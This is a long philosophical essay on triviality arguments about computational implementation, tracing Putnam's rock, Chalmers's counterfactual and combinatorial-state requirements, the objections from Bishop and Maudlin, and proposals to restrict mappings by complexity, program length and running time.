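Chalmers uses two machines that always output 0 to show how much this would still prove. One does nothing else. The other receives a number and works out whether it is prime, but outputs 0 at every step and at the end, whatever the result. We can't tell the machines apart from the outside, though only the second tests for primes. If Putnam is right, the first machine also implements the second machine's automaton.

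If having a mind consists in implementing the right automaton, and any system with the right behavior implements it, then having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. This is behaviorism, the view that functionalists hoped to improve on by including inner states. Putnam concluded that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

The extended result therefore doesn't imply that rocks have minds, because rocks don't behave like people. But if it holds, a computationalist can't use a difference in internal computation to explain why one of two systems with the same behavior is in pain and the other isn't. The extension also has the same gap as the original theorem. Putnam checks the transitions only for the inputs that the system actually receives, and Chalmers argues that an implementation must also respond correctly to the inputs it doesn't receive.

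Scheutz removes Putnam's restriction on inputs by treating the physical conditions at a system's boundary as its input states. Since the boundary never repeats an exact state either, he can label these conditions as freely as Putnam labels the interior. For the parity machine, we could label whatever reaches the rock's surface in the first minute as 1, in the second minute as 0, and in each of the next two minutes as 1. The rock would then receive the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and go through the correct states without a button.

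Scheutz concludes that every ordinary open system is a model of every finite-state automaton, including automata with inputs. His argument works only if we may label inputs however we like, so anyone who agrees with Putnam that an input must be something we could recognize as one will reject it. Scheutz takes the result as evidence that nobody had yet found an adequate account of implementation, and he remains optimistic about computationalism.

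### Sprevak's comparison

Sprevak compares four triviality arguments, by Hinckfuss, Searle, Putnam and, later, Chalmers, and finds that they differ in strength, scope and plausibility. Hinckfuss relies on chance and Searle on the complexity of a wall, whereas Putnam and Chalmers show how to construct the mapping. Chalmers also adds a clock and a dial to the system so that it would follow the automaton's rule from other starting states too. Sprevak still argues that the four arguments rule out the simple mapping account.

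This is a loss for computationalists because, as Curtis-Trudel points out, the account uses only the well-understood idea of a structure-preserving mapping and fits many kinds of computational model. Still, he reports that philosophers widely regard it as untenable. Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, describes the consequence for cognitive science. If every open system realizes every automaton, as Putnam concluded, then learning that a computational description is true of a brain tells us nothing about the brain.

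Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* combines this conclusion with computational sufficiency. Together they imply that minds are nearly everywhere, which is the difficulty for computationalism about minds. Someone who denies that rocks have minds has to give up sufficiency, restrict it to computations that the triviality arguments don't apply to, or require more of an implementation than a matching sequence of states.

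Most defenders of computationalism have added requirements for implementation. Sprevak thinks every added requirement has drawbacks, and he uses the triviality arguments to assess them. He tentatively favors pluralism, the view that more than one account of implementation is correct.

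## Does it help to require the right response to inputs that never came?

The best-known addition to the simple mapping account is counterfactual robustness, which requires that a system would also have followed the computation's rules from other states and inputs. A calculator that shows 4 after we enter 2 + 2 isn't adding unless it would have shown 7 had we entered 3 + 4. Chalmers built his 1996 reply to Putnam on this requirement. In the same paper he showed that it doesn't exclude enough by itself, so he proposed a different kind of automaton.

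### Reliable transitions

"If the rock is in *a*, it goes into *b*" can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, which logicians call a material conditional, the sentence is true if the rock goes into *b* every time it is in *a*, so it is true even of a rock that is never in *a*. Chalmers requires a *strong conditional*, meaning that if the rock were in *a*, however it got there, it would go into *b*.

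Putnam's rock satisfies only the material conditionals. If the automaton has the extra states C and D from the earlier example, the conditional about C is true only because the rock is never in a state that maps to C. Chalmers therefore changes the definition of implementation. The mapping f must map at least one physical state to each state of the automaton. For every transition P → Q in the automaton's rule, being in a physical state p with f(p) = P must also cause the system to enter a state q with f(q) = Q.

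The transitions the rock does make are also unreliable. Its surroundings constantly affect it, as Putnam assumes in deriving his Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. A little more sunlight at 12:01 might therefore have put it in a state outside all seven of his sets. In Chalmers's terms, the rock matches a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states in one run. Anything that implements the automaton will produce the trace if it starts in the right state, but a system can produce the trace without implementing the automaton.

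Putnam had already dismissed one argument from counterfactuals, which required that the rock would not have gone into *b* if it had not been in *a*. On David Lewis's analysis, the truth of such a claim depends on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Putnam thought similarity between worlds was vaguer than the notion it was supposed to clarify. Chalmers's conditionals don't rely on similarity, because they cover all situations in which the system is in *a*, however remote. But he adds "or perhaps most", which leaves some vagueness. Scheutz points out that a PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field, so if we allow no exceptions, no real computer passes. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, expects what counts as reliable to vary with context.

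### A clock and a dial

The robustness requirement is easy to meet for automata without inputs. Chalmers defines a *clock* as a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it, and a *dial* as a part with many possible states that stays in whichever one we put it in. Scratches on a rock could serve as a dial. He proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, even under the stronger definition.

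For the automaton with states A, B, C and D, we label each combination of clock state and dial state as follows.

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial 2 | C | D | C | D |

Suppose the dial is on 1 throughout the actual run. The system then goes through A, B, A, B, as Putnam's rock did. But if the dial had been on 2, the system would have gone from C to D and back, because the clock would still have moved one column to the right. For an automaton with more unreached states, we add more dial positions. The last column has no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of new states, and he thinks most continuous systems probably contain one. Sprevak notes that if a system lacked a clock and a dial, we could put a wristwatch inside it.

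Chalmers accepts the result but thinks automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Such an automaton's diagram has no branches, only one or more chains of states, each ending in a loop. A person has to be able to function in more than one way. A wind-up toy or a videotape of Chalmers's life could go through the same sequence of states as he does and still not think.

Someone who is blind, deaf and paralyzed seems to be a counterexample, since they have a mind but apparently no inputs. Chalmers replies that we can draw the system's boundary further in and treat stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the input. The person's visual cortex receives few signals, but it would still respond in complicated ways if it received more.

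### A record of the inputs is enough

A clock and a dial can't implement the parity machine, which needs inputs. The clock goes from state 1 to state 2 whether or not anyone presses the button. If state 1 is Even, state 2 would have to be Odd after a press and Even without one, but a mapping can't assign both to the same state.

The difficulty disappears if different inputs always leave the system in different states. Chalmers calls a part that does this an *input memory*, and a tape recorder is one example. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the tape contains exactly that sequence. We label each possible tape with the state that the parity machine would reach after reading it, so "1, 0, 1, 1" is Odd and "1, 0, 1, 1, 0" is also Odd. Adding a symbol to the tape always produces a tape with the right label, so every strong conditional is true under this mapping even though the recorder doesn't count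 anything.

In general, a system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton whose outputs depend on inputs in the same way as its own. The previous section described two machines that always output 0, one of which tests numbers for primality. If we add a tape recorder and a dial to the machine that doesn't test for primality, it implements the prime tester's automaton. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but writes that "it seems that we are stuck with it." If minds depend on automata of this kind, any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances have the same mental life, provided each carries a video camera and a dial.

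He also argues for the same conclusion without using the camera. A theorem about finite-state automata implies that any two with the same input-output behavior implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behavior. For the two machines above, this automaton has one state and always outputs 0. Suppose that when a system implements both a complicated automaton and a simpler one, and either is enough to produce its behavior, the system's mental properties come from the simpler one. Then systems that behave alike must have the same mental properties. A functionalist who wants to avoid behaviorism has to reject that assumption or, as Chalmers does, stop using finite-state automata to describe minds.

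As Sprevak notes, Peter Godfrey-Smith later obtained a similar result under weaker conditions. Godfrey-Smith separates a system's inner control part from the devices that turn outside events into inner signals and inner signals into behavior. If these devices can be as complicated as we like, they can give a system with an unremarkable interior the right behavior, and we can then label the interior's states to fit the computation we want. Requiring humanlike inputs and outputs doesn't prevent this, because the devices supply them. A functionalist would also have to limit how much of the processing the devices do.

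### Combinatorial-state automata

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of component values, each of which must match a separate part of the physical system. One example is a counter of button presses that returns to 0 after 3. Its state has two components, a high and a low binary digit, and its input is 1 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise.

| High, low | Input | Next high, low |
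|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The counter has 2² = 4 states and 2 inputs, so there are 8 strong conditionals. Three presses in a row take it from 0 to 3 and use only three of them, but an implementation must satisfy the other five as well. With *n* binary components and *k* possible inputs there are 2ⁿ × *k* conditionals, so twenty components and one binary input give 2,097,152. We don't have to check them one at a time if we know how the parts interact. For example, the next low digit depends only on the current low digit and the input.

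An ordinary automaton with four states and two inputs also has eight conditionals, and for every finite combinatorial-state automaton there is a finite-state automaton that can simulate it. The difference is that Chalmers requires the physical system to have a distinct region for each component of the combinatorial-state automaton. Because the table has a row for every combination of values, the system must also work correctly when the high part's condition at one moment is combined with the low part's condition at another.

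The tape-recorder trick now fails. Suppose an automaton has three components, and we give each corresponding part of the physical system its own record of the inputs. The first part's next condition then depends only on its own past and the input, whereas the automaton's rule will almost certainly make it depend on the other components too. In the counter, a press changes the high digit only if the low digit is 1. During an ordinary run, the high part could still change when it should, because its record shows whether the number of presses so far is odd. But the table also covers the case in which the low part alone is in a different condition. The high part should then respond differently to the next press, but it would respond the same way because its own record would be unchanged.

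Every part could copy the records of all the others at each step. This works, but each record roughly triples in length per step, so after 100 steps it is about 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original length. With *n* parts, the factor is *n* per step. Chalmers estimates that for an automaton complex enough for cognition, the system would grow to the edge of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex combinatorial-state automaton does so because its parts really interact in the right way.

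He considers this a satisfactory answer to Putnam, although he admits that the ever-growing system is logically possible and shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring every state to be causally relevant, but he doesn't work out either idea. If computational sufficiency holds only as a law of nature, we learn nothing about minds from a system that could never exist. But if it holds as a matter of logic, we have to say whether the ever-growing system would have a mind.

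### What fraction of automata survives?

The paper Tomasik linked in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion defends robustness by counting automata. Under the counterfactual requirement, a physical system can realize at most a vanishingly small fraction of the automata it could realize if we were free to repurpose its causal structure as needed.

The press counter suggests why. Each of the eight rows in its table could end in any of four states, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible tables for two binary components and one binary input. A physical system with two parts, two conditions for each part, and a two-valued input satisfies exactly one of these tables once we fix the labels. We can swap the two parts, the two values of either part, and the two values of the input, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 labelings. So the system implements at most 16 of the 65,536 tables. With a third binary component,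 it would implement at most 96 of about 281 trillion.

This calculation assumes a fixed way of dividing the system into parts and grouping its exact physical states. A real object allows many divisions and groupings, and each could add more tables. A tiny fraction of an enormous number can also still be enormous. The paper discusses an "absolutist" critic who wants each system to perform only one computation, or close to one, and who would not accept this result. We can answer the dilemma about suffering without getting the number that low. If a system suffers whenever it performs a computation sufficient for suffering, we need to know only whether the remaining computations include one of these. The count makes that unlikely for an arbitrary object, but it can't settle any particular case.

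### Objections to the remedy

Jack Copeland had tried to exclude Searle's wall with a similar requirement. He accepts only "honest" labelings, which are not constructed after the event and which make the right counterfactuals true. In 1998 Scheutz argued that his own construction, which treats the conditions at a wall's surface as inputs, meets both requirements. He says its labelings aren't constructed after the event, because the recipe for them covers every possible input string. And they meet the counterfactual requirement "vacuously", because each labeling is defined for only one input string, so it makes no sense to ask what would have happened with another.

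Chalmers introduced strong conditionals to exclude this kind of vacuous satisfaction. A recipe that gives a new mapping for each input string doesn't provide a single mapping that would have worked for all of them. Scheutz's construction also covers only finite-state automata. But it does show that Copeland's two requirements need to be stated more exactly, which was Scheutz's main purpose.

Sprevak thinks Chalmers has done more than anyone else to explain implementation, but he raises three challenges to the use of combinatorial-state automata. One is that the account isn't general enough. Chalmers says we can apply his definition to any Turing machine or program by redescribing it as a combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak agrees that the redescription can have the same inputs and outputs, but he denies that it preserves the method. A Turing machine has a head that controls the process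 and a tape that holds data, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 the head must pass over all the squares between. In the redescription, head and tape are components in one long list, and any component may affect any other in a single step. We could mark some components as "data" and others as "control", but each new computer design would need different marks. This is a serious problem for a general theory of implementation. It is less serious for the reply to Putnam, which needs only one class of automata that is rich enough for minds and hard to implement.

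Sprevak also finds the mapping itself unclear. If it relates physical states to abstract ones, the abstract states apparently have to exist, and many philosophers doubt that mathematical objects do. If the mapping depends on minds in some way, so does computation, and we can no longer use computation to explain minds in nonmental terms. But measurement also relies on mappings between physical things and mathematical ones, so the problem isn't specific to computationalism.

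Triviality remains a challenge even when the components occupy separate regions. Sprevak picks *n* neighboring regions inside an ordinary object and treats the conditions at their shared borders as inputs and outputs between them. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's method it implements any finite-state automaton we like, with the border conditions labeled to match. If we choose *n* automata whose states together follow the rule of the combinatorial-state automaton, the object as a whole appears to implement that automaton.

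This works for one run. Sprevak says it isn't hard to modify the result so that the transitions hold counterfactually, but he doesn't give the modification, and Chalmers's argument about growing records suggests that it is very hard. If one region were in its noon condition while another was in its condition from a minute later, each would have to go into a state with the right label. That requires each region to be sensitive to the present condition of all the others, and Putnam's method doesn't ensure this.

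Sprevak argues more convincingly that separate regions aren't necessary. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry different values through the same space, and early computers stored many values as pulses traveling through one tube of mercury. Chalmers mentions virtual memory, in which a computer moves a stored value from place to place as space becomes free. But some condition of independence is still essential. Without one, we could define "the high digit is 1" as any disjunction of states of the whole system, and a combinatorial-state automaton would be no harder to implement than a finite-state one. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, proposes information-based criteria for deciding whether substates are independent, while Sprevak prefers to look at what the physical features represent.

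Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith also disagree about how strictly to read the table. Chalmers has argued that every physical state with a given label must work with every labeled physical state of another component. Godfrey-Smith considers this too strict for anything that ages, because one part of the system would have to work in its young condition while the rest was old. Surely an aging brain can keep implementing the same automaton without passing that test. But if parts only have to fit together when they come from the same period, we again allow labels that change with time. Curtis-Trudel concludes that none of the replies to Putnam and Searle has emerged as a clear winner.

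### Can an unused branch affect experience?

Robustness might be a good condition on computing even if experience couldn't depend on it. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a robot, R₁, whose program reproduces the fine-grained organization of a system that has experiences. The robot looks at a red square for a fixed period and keeps reporting the square's color. The input never changes, so the program takes only one branch at each branching point. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time until he has a robot, R₂, whose states follow one another in a single sequence.

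All the robots in this series go through the same sequence of states and give the same reports. If R₁ has a vivid experience of red and R₂ has none, the experience must fade or stop somewhere in the series. Yet each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking some states that neither enters. Bishop finds it implausible that this could affect experience, so he concludes that R₁ and R₂ have the same experience. But Putnam's method finds such a sequence of states in any open system. In *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, Bishop (2004) argues that if the robot is happy purely because of the states it goes through, so is a cup of tea. He thinks this is absurd and rejects the claim that running a program is enough for experience.

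Tim Maudlin had made a similar argument in 1989 with an imaginary machine called Olympia. Olympia goes through one fixed run with very little activity, and idle machinery would take over if anything went differently. With this machinery connected, Olympia satisfies the counterfactuals. If we block the connection, it doesn't, although everything that actually happens stays the same. In Chalmers's summary, Maudlin doubts that blocking a connection in a part where nothing is happening could change or remove an experience. Since computation requires the counterfactuals, Maudlin concludes that cognition isn't based on computation. Chalmers says this argument needs an in-depth treatment of its own, which he doesn't attempt in the paper.

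Tomasik shares Bishop's concern and gives a version with ordinary software. Let R be a complicated Python program that is conscious, by Chalmers's standards, when it runs on the input X. We already know which values its variables will take on X, so we write these values into the code and call the result R′. Many conditional branches in R′ now have no purpose, so we delete the ones that never run and get R″. If robustness is necessary, R″ is less conscious than R even on the same input, though it performs roughly the same operations. Tomasik doesn't think there is a further fact about whether R″ is conscious, so this troubles him less than it would a realist, and he can treat robustness as one consideration among several.

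Bishop considers two objections before he turns to Chalmers's. Douglas Hofstadter had complained that a similar mapping of Searle's wasn't science because it was constructed after the event. Bishop replies that we could run the robot twice, from the same initial state and with the same input. We would know the input before the second run and could prepare the mapping in advance, but a deterministic robot goes through the same states both times, and our knowledge can't affect what it experiences. Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist, objected that whether a machine recognizes strings in a language depends on how it would have treated other strings, not just on getting one answer right. Bishop agrees about recognition, which is an ability by definition, but he sees no reason to think that having an experience is an ability in the same sense.

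### The replies and their costs

A computationalist can insist that implementation is dispositional, meaning that it depends on what a system would do. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a chess program can answer openings that its opponents never play. On this view, removing the unused branches takes away a real property of the system. Chalmers takes this position about cognition when he says that sensitivity to different inputs shows that real cognitive mechanisms are present.

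With this requirement, two systems could differ in experience even though everything that happens in them is the same. Many people find this hard to believe about pain. They would expect a pain at noon to depend on what is going on in the brain at noon, not on whether some idle circuit is still connected. A functionalist may answer that functionalism has always identified pain with a causal role, and that causal roles involve dispositions. This answer is consistent, but a functionalist who gives it must accept the consequence that Bishop and Maudlin consider implausible.

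Chalmers replies to Bishop that pruning changes the robot's causal structure, since R₁ is sensitive to its input and R₂, like a clockwork toy, is not. Bishop responds by imagining a sensor fault that fixes R₁'s stored image on a red square, whatever is in front of the camera. R₁ would then always report a red square, as R₂ does, and Bishop thinks losing sensitivity in this way couldn't affect R₁'s experience.

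The two cases differ, however, because the fault leaves the whole program intact. If the stored image had been blue, R₁ would have reported blue, but R₂ wouldn't have. Chalmers draws the same distinction for a blind, deaf and paralyzed person, whose brain would still respond if signals reached it. So the damaged sensor shows that experience doesn't require sensitivity to the *outside* world, though it may still require internal sensitivity. Anyone who relies on this distinction has to say how much internal sensitivity a mind needs, and whether experience disappears gradually or all at once as we delete branches.

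Mallah argues against the assumption that experience can't change in small steps like these. In his partial-brain argument, a brain loses one piece after another while the remaining part receives the same signals at its edges as before, so the surviving neurons behave as they did. Eventually no brain is left, so the experience must have faded or stopped at some point, even though each step seemed too small to matter. Perhaps removing branches can also make experience fade or stop.

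This reply could weaken one of computationalists' own arguments. Bishop adapted his series of robots from Chalmers's fading qualia argument, in which chips gradually replace the neurons in a brain. Chalmers finds it implausible that the person's experience would fade while they still reported it as vivid, so he concludes that the organization matters and the material doesn't. That conclusion is harder to defend if experience can fade while reports stay the same. A computationalist can point out that the chips preserve every disposition and the pruning doesn't, but then the argument depends more on that difference and less on the implausibility of unnoticed fading.

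The intuition that pruning changes nothing important is strongest when the pruning is light. If we delete only the branches that never run, the program still adds whatever numbers are in its registers and would have produced different sums from different numbers, so it keeps much of its robustness. If we also replace every calculation with its result, R″ becomes closer to a list of outputs, and it is no longer obvious that it performs the same operations as R.

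A computationalist could therefore grant that a lightly pruned robot still sees red but deny that the tea does. The robot has registers that affect one another, while the tea has nothing corresponding to them except under labels we assign for a single run. This position avoids both panpsychism and the claim that every unused branch matters. But it gives up Chalmers's requirement that an implementation satisfy *every* conditional in the table, so the computationalist needs another principle for deciding which conditionals a mind can do without.

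## Can simple mappings be preferred to contrived ones?

The labels that would turn a cup of tea into a happy robot are far more complicated than those that turn a lamp into a parity machine. This suggests another reply to Putnam and Searle, which is to restrict the mapping instead of the physical system. Copeland and AlexMennen both suspected that we can construct a contrived mapping only by doing the computation ourselves. If they are right, we could accept mappings that are simple compared with the computation and reject those that contain its results or have to repeat its steps. But "simple" can mean quick to carry out or short to write down, and some mappings are only one of these.

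### A waterfall that plays chess

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) looks at how much work it takes to use a mapping. His example is a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. If the laws of physics are reversible, two different starting states never lead to the same final state. So n different starting states, s₁ to sₙ, lead to n different final states, t₁ to tₙ. Let σ be any rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to n. We label each starting state sᵢ with i and each final state tᵢ with σ(i). If σ takes 1 to 3, for example, we write 1 on s₁ and 3 on t₁. A waterfall that starts in the state labeled i then always ends in the state labeled σ(i). The rule σ could represent a chess program, so the waterfall seems to play chess.

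This mapping covers n starting states, whereas Putnam's covers a single run. Aaronson objects that it doesn't help anyone who wants a chess move. To get one, we would have to turn the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and turn the final state into a move. Computer scientists call an efficient translation of this kind a reduction. But we can't label t₁ until we have worked out σ(1), which is the move we wanted.

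Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't consult it and needs about the same time and memory. He has no proof, and he says we can't be sure without detailed knowledge of how waterfalls behave. But he calls the approach "perfectly observer-independent", because whether access to a system makes a problem easier to solve depends on the system and the problem, not on anyone's interests.

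For the test to work, the translator must not be too powerful. Computer scientists had the same difficulty in defining the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). If a problem L counted as hardest whenever a polynomial-time algorithm with access to answers to L could solve every other problem in P, then every problem in P would be hardest. The algorithm could ignore L and solve the other problem by itself. One common remedy is to give the algorithm far less memory. Aaronson concludes that calling a waterfall computation equivalent to a chess computation means something only if we can translate between them with resources too weak to solve either problem.

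We can apply Aaronson's test to the parity machine. Suppose the translator handles one symbol at a time and has no memory, so it can't find the parity of a string by itself. With the lamp, it can do so by pressing the button for each 1 and checking at the end whether the lamp is on. The tape recorder from the previous section doesn't help, because it only stores the symbols and the translator still can't count them. So the test excludes the tape recorder, which counterfactual robustness alone does not.

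A critic could say that Aaronson assumes his conclusion when he requires a "reasonable" encoding of the waterfall's states. He replies that every computational problem presupposes some encoding. Factoring is trivial if the numbers arrive as lists of their prime factors, but nobody concludes that factoring is easy. Similarly, if an encoding of the waterfall already contained the solutions to chess problems, calling the task a waterfall problem would be misleading. This is a good answer for mathematical problems, where someone has specified how the input is encoded, but nobody has done that for a brain or a rock. For those systems, we can measure how much computation each encoding requires instead of looking for the reasonable one.

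We also have to count actual steps, because complexity theory mostly describes how the required resources grow with problem size, while a mind that exists for seven minutes performs one finite computation. Aaronson discusses a similar difficulty with chess. Perfect play on an *n* × *n* board takes exponential time, but on the ordinary 8 × 8 board it takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and so technically no obstacle. He answers that constants this large are rare enough for growth rates to remain a good guide. For implementation, we can compare the number of steps in the translation with the number in the computation.

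### Counting as computing

David Manheim applies similar reasoning to Putnam's rock, replacing it with a list of consecutive integers. He maps 1 to the first step of a Turing machine's run, 2 to the second, and so on. If the rock performs the computation, so does the list. Manheim thinks the list clearly doesn't, and he concludes that the computing happens wherever someone worked out the mapping.

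One reader objected that if some function maps the movements of shaken popcorn to the computation of a mind, that function exists whether or not anyone works it out. Nobody has written down the function from brain states to computational states either, and people are conscious anyway. Manheim answered a related objection by saying that it makes no difference if the computing took place earlier. His nerve impulses take milliseconds to reach his fingers, but that doesn't mean his fingers are thinking. His answer doesn't help if nobody ever did the computing.

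The objection is right that an unbuilt mapping computes nothing. But we can restate the point without the history. Any device that carried out the mapping would have to do nearly all of the computation itself, and it would have no more to do if we replaced the rock with a list of integers. We also can't say that the popcorn and the mapping together have the mind. Another reader compared this to Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Some people reply to Searle that the man and the book together understand Chinese. But the book at least directs what the man does, whereas the mapping has no effect on the popcorn.

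Manheim also claims that mapping the states of arbitrary Turing machines to integers would solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. When a reader asked how the mapping and the halting problem are connected, Manheim explained that someone has to compute the mapping in advance, which would take forever if the machine never halts.

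This part of Manheim's argument fails. To find the state that goes with the integer N, we run the machine for N steps, or until it stops if that comes first, so we don't need to know whether it would have stopped later. Putnam also needs only a mapping for each finite run, not a finished mapping for every machine at once. A reader asked why it wasn't enough to consider machines whose runs are short enough to complete, and Manheim replied only that his claim was about all machines.

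Others doubted that Manheim had refuted anything, since excluding some interpretations doesn't tell us in general which computations a system performs. He granted that "refuting" might be too strong a word, but thought we can tell that something isn't on fire without being able to define fire. This seems fair if we only want to exclude the rock.

### Rules fixed in advance

The engineers of a real computer decide which voltages count as 1 and which as 0 before anyone runs a program, and the same mapping applies whether the machine is sorting a list or playing chess. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call a device a "constructed computer" if its designers know in advance how its physical variables correspond to logical ones. In *Taking Occam Seriously*, an online discussion that took up Searle's wall, a commenter points out that the screen and keyboard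 through which we interpret a PC also stay the same while a program runs. With a wall, we would have to keep adding to the interpretation as the molecules moved.

We can't require that someone chose the rule, because nobody chose one for the brain. Wolpert and Korbel call brains, cells and insect colonies "non-constructed computers", for which scientists must infer or impose a decoding, and they stress that many decodings may fit. We could still require, for brains as for laptops, that one unchanging rule work for many inputs and at many times.

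This requirement does not pick out a single computation. Wolpert and Korbel consider a natural system that can act as a universal Turing machine, meaning one that runs any program on any data if its starting state encodes both. They show that the system implements every program separately, because for each program we can ignore the starting states that encode a different one. There are infinitely many programs, so the system performs infinitely many computations under equally straightforward mappings. But this is fairly harmless for the popcorn problem, because the system runs a program only after starting in a state that encodes it.

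Being able to state the rule in advance is not enough either. We can write down "Let tick *t* of this clock stand for step *t* of the program" before the clock starts, and this rule is definite, never changes, and works for every tick. To exclude it, we have to measure something about the rule itself.

### Weighting mappings by length

Tomasik suggests weighting each mapping by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which he takes to be the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that converts a complete description of the physical system into a description of the computation, step by step. The weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so one extra bit halves it and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

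Suppose a memory has a million cells, and a 500-bit program can locate them all and read every high voltage as 1. A gerrymandered mapping might instead assign 1 or 0 to a high voltage separately for each cell. If these assignments follow no pattern, listing them takes about a million more bits, so the mapping's weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^1,000,000.

As Tomasik points out, this weighting gives trivial computations high weight. An automaton that goes from A to B on any input fits every system, since we can call everything before noon A and everything after noon B. Short runs also have simple mappings. Putnam's mapping for a rock uses only seven labels for seven minutes, and the labels follow a simple pattern. This doesn't matter much if no computation that simple is enough for a mind.

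A reader of Manheim's argument proposed a relative version of the measure. Suppose we had a detailed record of one second in a meditating person's nervous system and another of a sandstorm. The measure would be the length of the shortest program that produces the nervous-system record from the sandstorm record, divided by the length of the shortest program that produces it with no input. A ratio near 0 would mean that the sandstorm record supplies most of the information needed to produce the nervous-system record. The reader expected a ratio near 1, which would mean that it supplies almost none.

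### A clock with a short mapping

A program's length and running time can differ enormously. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits starts from a blank memory of a million bits and runs for a billion steps. We could map the ticks of a clock to the steps of this run by writing out the whole contents of the memory for each tick. This takes 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁵ bits, so the mapping has negligible weight unless there is a shorter way to state it.

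But the mapping can be shorter if it contains the program. The rule "for tick *t*, run the program for *t* steps and give the contents of the memory" takes about 10,000 bits for the program and a little more for the instruction. So K is only about 10,000, although working out what a tick stands for takes up to a billion steps. As a compromise, we could store the memory's contents at every millionth step and run the program from the latest stored state.

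| Mapping from the clock | Length in bits | Program steps needed for one tick |
|---|---|---|
| Store every state | about 10¹⁵ | none |
| Store every millionth state | about 10⁹ | fewer than 10⁶ |
| Store only the program | about 10⁴ | up to 10⁹ |

Tomasik's weight may therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose it takes 100,000 bits to describe where a particular laptop keeps its data. While the laptop runs our program, its mapping has a weight proportional to 2⁻¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and the clock's has a weight proportional to about 2⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The clock would then count as a far better implementation of the program than the laptop that is actually running it.

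A limit on running time excludes the clock's short mapping. Reading the laptop's memory takes roughly a million operations, one for each bit, however long the program has been running. Interpreting the clock takes more work the longer the program goes on, because it requires running the program. But a time limit alone would admit the complete table, which only requires looking up an entry, so we need to limit both length and time.

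How we combine length and running time also matters. Some measures of complexity add the logarithm of the running time to the length. The base-2 logarithm of a billion steps is only about 30, so the short mapping would go from 10,000 bits to 10,030 and lose hardly any weight relative to the laptop's. If each step counted as much as a bit, the same mapping would score about a billion.

### Limits on translation in mathematics

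Mathematicians face the same problem when they ask whether a continuous system, such as a moving fluid, can simulate a Turing machine. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) use an encoder E, which turns the machine's states into physical states, and a decoder D, which turns them back. Encoding a state and then decoding it must give the original state, so D(E(s)) = s. If a physical state decodes to s, then after a suitable number of steps the system must be in a state that decodes to T(s), the machine's next state. E and D must also finish within a time limit that depends on the length of the machine's state.

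Cotler and Rezchikov warn that without the limit, the encoder and decoder could do all the computing and the definition would become essentially trivial. The limit excludes clocks whose states take longer to decode with every tick. A lookup table would not work either, because a single finite decoder has to handle infinitely many possible states.

Some systems do meet the definition. Cotler and Rezchikov construct a smooth transformation of a disk that simulates a universal Turing machine with a fast encoder and decoder. The simulation is *robust*, meaning it tolerates a small error in the physical state. They also prove that many other systems can't do this, including any that preserve volume in a space of finite volume.

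The proof uses a counter, which a universal machine must be able to simulate. To tolerate errors, the system must represent each number by a region of states with positive volume. The regions can't overlap, or one physical state would stand for two numbers. The system has to carry the region for 1 into the region for 2, the region for 2 into the region for 3, and so on. Since it preserves volume, each region must be at least as large as the one before. Infinitely many such regions would have infinite total volume, but the space of states has finite volume.

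Computationalists hope for this kind of selective result, but it doesn't settle the case of the rock. The proof works for any time limit, but it relies on robustness and on a counter with no largest number. A person's lifetime involves only finitely many computational states if a computer can simulate it, and a finite number of regions could fit into a finite space. For finite computations, we still have to compare lengths and running times.

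### Choosing a language and a cut-off

K depends on the language we write the programs in. Switching between any two general-purpose languages can change K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, switching makes no practical difference when we compare 10¹⁵ bits with 10,000. But it could reverse the order of two mappings whose lengths are within a few hundred bits of each other, and it could change their relative weights by an enormous factor. Someone could also design a language in which one symbol stands for the whole mapping from the shaken popcorn to the torture computation. If we reject that language as contrived, we have to explain what makes our own language better.

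A strict cut-off on the length of the interpreting program is also hard to defend. Paul Almond considers a mind that corresponds to a program of 10²¹ bits. He doubts that the mind would exist if the shortest interpreting program that could find it had 10²¹ bits, but would not exist if that program had one more bit. Tomasik's weights avoid this sudden change because each extra bit only makes the mapping count for less.

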